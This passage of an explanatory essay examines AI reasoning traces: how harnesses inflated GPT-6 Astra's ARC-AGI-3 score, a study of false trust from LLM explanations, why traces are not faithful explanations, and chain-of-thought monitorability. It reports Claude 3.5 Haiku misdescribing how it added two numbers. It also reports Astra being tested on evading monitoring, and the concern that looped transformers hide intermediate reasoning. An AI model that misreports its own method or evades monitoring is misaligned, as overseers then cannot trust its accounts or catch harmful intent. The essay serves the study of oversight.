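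Varying the mazes could help distinguish search from averaging. Suppose two routes leave a fork and one ends at a wall. An ideal averaging network would never show the blocked route. A network that searches over denoising steps would show both routes at first, and the blocked one should remain for more steps the further the wall is from the fork. If the choice instead depends on the random initial noise, the network should often settle on the blocked route.

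The most direct test would plant an error in the unfinished video, as in the experiments on language models. In a video of colliding balls, an experimenter could take the model's estimate of the clean video, move one ball in the few frames just after its second collision, and add the noise back. If the model uses its unfinished video as an intermediate result, the third and fourth collisions should change over the following denoising steps to match the false position. If the model returns the ball to its old path, the edit may have been too small, or the network may be recomputing the outcome from the first frames. Repeating the edit at different steps, in both causal and joint models, would show when the unfinished video starts to affect the outcome and whether its influence passes from frame to frame.

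## What a wrong account of the mechanism does to evaluation and trust

How a model reaches an answer matters when people rely on an account of the mechanism to decide what a test score measures, or whether to believe an answer they can't check. Someone who only wants the way out of a maze doesn't need to know whether a video model found it in the frames or in the denoising steps.

### One model, two scores

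ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

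The scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model's moves to the game and controls what the model receives at each turn. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's hidden trace from one turn to the next, and it condenses long records of the game, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

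OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features had already raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens. In the official harness of the time, that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, Sol also lost access to its oldest moves.

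ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model works before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score in the Standard column more than triples between low and maximum effort, but in the other column it hardly changes. Someone who saw only the Standard column might conclude that Astra's success depends on a lot of reasoning before each move. Effort probably matters more there because the model doesn't have its earlier work and needs a long trace at every turn to reconstruct it. But the scores in the other column are so close to 100% that more effort could barely raise them.

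It is also unclear which feature of the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the setting "none" turns the hidden trace off completely, there was no trace to keep, and something else must have raised the score. ARC Prize does not explain what the setting leaves running, and neither its post nor OpenAI's gives a score with only one of the two features on.

Many people then compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had printed that comparison itself. The mismatched figures make Astra's score look nearly thirteen times as high as Sol's. In the Standard harness it was eight times as high, which is still a very large improvement.

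The headline of that article makes the opposite mistake. A prompt rewriter can give a video model a finished solution, but the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, only returns Astra's own earlier work to it. Sol scored 38.3% with similar features, so they can't by themselves account for the 99.9% that Astra and the adapter achieved together.

ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled, because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the settings in its own products. This is reasonable advice for a customer, though it also favours OpenAI.

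In a third harness, Astra could run code and wrote its own search programs and route planners for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

### Does a readable trace make people trust wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how traces affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each person eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. They chose the problems so that DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

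There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. The others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The study's measure of "false trust" is

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
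|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no trace, but they accepted wrong ones at practically the same rate, and their false trust was lower. The table therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. It also doesn't support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as showing that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers than the answer alone does.

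The statistical tests compare each group with the one that saw arguments for and against. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with a trace, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 2.19, so there may be no difference. The gap of 7.1 percentage points corresponds to an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.14, below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The evidence against one-sided arguments is stronger, since they raised the odds by a factor of 1.73, with an interval from 1.11 to 2.70.

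Participants' opinions of the traces give a better reason for concern. After each problem, the team asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers. The published figures imply that they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so people who found a trace helpful could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Cause and effect are uncertain, because someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call the trace helpful.

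The arguments in favour of the answer scored highest on the same question, with 83% of responses calling them helpful. Yet these arguments could not have described how R1 reached its answer, because another model wrote them afterwards without access to R1's computation. Evidently, people's feeling that they understand a model is not a reliable sign that they do.

Half of the answers in the study were wrong by design. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust with a trace would have been about 7%. The trace may do little harm where people can check an answer easily. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, people who read the raw trace judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, which the paper attributes to easy questions with clear answers.

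### Why a trace is not an explanation

Researchers also treat traces as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 presented the chain as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

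The team argues that an explanation of a model's decision must meet three conditions. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the answer. Hint experiments show that traces can fail the last condition. Anthropic's research includes an example of a sound account that was false. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through a stored pattern for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. The model gave this account after the answer, so it was not a trace in the sense used here, but a trace could contain the same false description.

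Barez and colleagues think the mismatch has a structural cause. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, often reaching the same result by several routes, while text presents steps one at a time. Even an honest attempt to describe the computation would therefore leave much of it out. They note that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one most experiments use, because it requires the steps to be correct as well as to match the model's computation. Suppose a model adds 29 and 57 by dropping the carry, and its trace shows the dropped carry. The trace would not be faithful by their definition, yet an engineer could see from it exactly what to fix. An accurate account of a bad method is more useful for finding faults than a correct derivation the model never used.

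The paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign. According to the trace, there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who take the trace as an explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

Barez and colleagues value traces for communication and don't recommend abandoning them. They advise against interpreting a model from its trace alone, and they recommend that researchers test faithfulness rigorously where decisions depend on it and develop methods to check whether the steps caused the answer. Those methods include altering the steps, training a second model to recognise steps that had no influence, and intervening on the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that altered steps may differ so much from the model's own writing that its response is misleading, as the experiments with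 inserted sentences about blackmail also suggested.

The team also considers an objection from people who find traces useful without believing they are faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification against the patient's symptoms, and if it holds up, its origin makes little difference. This is a good defence of the trace as an argument, but it doesn't help a doctor predict whether the model will diagnose the next patient correctly, because that depends on the matching.

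### Reading traces for safety

Developers also read traces, often with the help of another model, to look for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. The extent to which they can do this is called monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes it in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity".

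*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) builds on that argument. Developers can typically monitor current models on tasks that require their traces. On long serial tasks, as the theory predicts, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a reader may find them. But nothing guarantees that those results will stay readable. More reinforcement learning could change how models write, and new designs could move the intermediate work from the text into the activations.

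A trace can be useful for this purpose without being a complete report. Suppose a model does something it shouldn't in 1% of its runs, and its trace contains a warning sign in 60% of those runs and in 1% of the others. A warning sign raises the chance that something is wrong from 1% to about 38%, so the developer can check those runs first. But 40% of the problems come with no warning sign, and its absence lowers the chance only to about 0.4%, so a clean trace is weak reassurance.

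The *Pragmatic Way* paper proposes two measures. Legibility is how well a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Neither measures *report*, since a trace showing the textbook method of addition would score well on both even if the model had used a stored pattern. The paper also advises developers not to train models to score well on these measures, because the scores would then stop being reliable.

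OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, called the decrease "substantial". OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The company said that it took the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace.

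Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers several times before producing a token. This adds serial computation without adding text. The safety experts Fortune quoted feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's intermediate steps, though they did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

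Kambhampati and colleagues would welcome some of the changes that worry these experts. They argue that if intermediate tokens exist to help the model, developers should optimise them for accuracy alone, even if the result is no longer language. They mention early evidence that steps made of arbitrary lists of numbers, with no corresponding words, can improve accuracy further. DeepSeek found with R1 that making the steps more readable reduced performance.

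Their argument is strong for users deciding whether to believe an answer, because a trace that merely looks like human reasoning gives them little reason to. It is weaker for developers who monitor models. A trace is useful to them if warning signs appear more often when something is wrong, even if it isn't faithful throughout. They would lose those signs if the trace had no words. How much accuracy is worth giving up to keep traces in words depends on how reliable the signs are, and the evidence from Astra suggests that developers can't assume this reliability stays constant from one model to the next.

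### The case for judging models by results

A wrong account of the mechanism matters less if people can judge a model by what it achieves. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes this view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up research, and that discussing what they can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. Melanie Mitchell's comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, supports him. She said it relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody understands, and scientists use it because it seems to work.

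There is a serious argument that we can judge a model's results without knowing how it produced them. Biologists can find out how often AlphaFold is right by comparing its predictions with structures measured in a laboratory, so they don't need a theory of the network. A correct proof is correct whether the model reasoned, retrieved it or guessed. Anyone who had concluded from the flaws in models' traces that the models could not solve research problems in mathematics would have been wrong.

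Kambhampati and colleagues, who are among Bubeck's critics, agree with him that trust should rest on checking the solution. They object to using the trace as a substitute for that check. Bubeck goes beyond judging by results when he says the model reasons as a human would, since a result alone can't establish that.

But the comparison with AlphaFold is limited. AlphaFold does one kind of task, and its long record on that task is a good guide to its next prediction. A language model answers all kinds of questions, including many on which it has no record. It also gives a fluent argument with each answer, which can persuade people who have no other way to judge the answer.

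### When checking the result is enough

Judging by results works best for proofs. Once a mathematician or a program such as Lean has verified every line, the proof is correct no matter how the model found it. If a program does the checking, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

Code is a slightly weaker case. If a program passes 1,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.3% of such inputs. That estimate doesn't apply to inputs of a different kind, and the tests detect only errors that someone thought to check for. VIPER found the same problem in video, where a check of the last frame passed many videos in which earlier frames broke the rules.

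A wrong account of the mechanism does most harm when conditions differ from those of the test. Anyone who inferred from Sora 2's success with square mazes that it could solve mazes in general would have been wrong about hexagonal ones. Similarly, GPT-5.2's score on ARC puzzles would have overestimated its performance on the same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols. Both original scores were accurate, and the error would have come from assuming without evidence that the model was following a general procedure.

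Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer "for the right reason" so that they can trust a model even in fields where they can't verify its answers. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. An experimenter can test this reliability without looking inside the model, by changing the length, format or setting of a problem while keeping the method the same. Such tests still measure results, but they are more demanding than a single benchmark score. They can't cover every situation a model will encounter, so understanding the mechanism remains useful for predicting which changes will make it fail.

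Other questions have no answer that anyone can check at the time. Nobody can look up whether a company should have hired a particular applicant, and the model may give sensible reasons for each decision. The résumé experiments revealed the influence of applicants' names, but only across many controlled comparisons. A manager who reads one decision and its trace can't check the answer, and the trace doesn't reliably show what caused it.

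### What to report with a result

Most of these errors would be harder to make if every published result came with three pieces of information: which of the five claims the experiment tested, on which system, and with which components active. Applied to some well-known results, this looks as follows:

| Result | Claim tested | System | Active components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | None by itself | GPT-6 Astra at high effort | Retained hidden trace and compaction |
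| 98.9% on GSM8K from spoken answers | None, because no run left out the video | Sora 2 | Unknown; probably a prompt rewriter |
| Swapped traces work as well as correct ones on mazes | *Content* (false) | Transformer with 380 million parameters, trained only on mazes | The model alone |
| A hint changes the answer but does not appear in the trace | *Report* (false when the hint caused the change) | Qwen model with 14 billion parameters | The model alone |

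The first two rows contain the highest scores but test none of the claims. ARC Prize's full table comes close to testing *gain* because it includes runs in both harnesses with reasoning effort set to "none", but it doesn't specify what that setting switches off.

The same practice would help with trace length, which people often take as a sign of effort. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that companies charge users for hidden tokens. A customer therefore can't tell whether a longer trace improved the answer. A developer could publish accuracy at several trace lengths, keeping the harness and tools constant.

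Outsiders often can't fill in the last column because companies don't disclose every component of their products. Writing "unknown" there still helps, because readers then know to credit the score to the whole product and not to the model or its trace.
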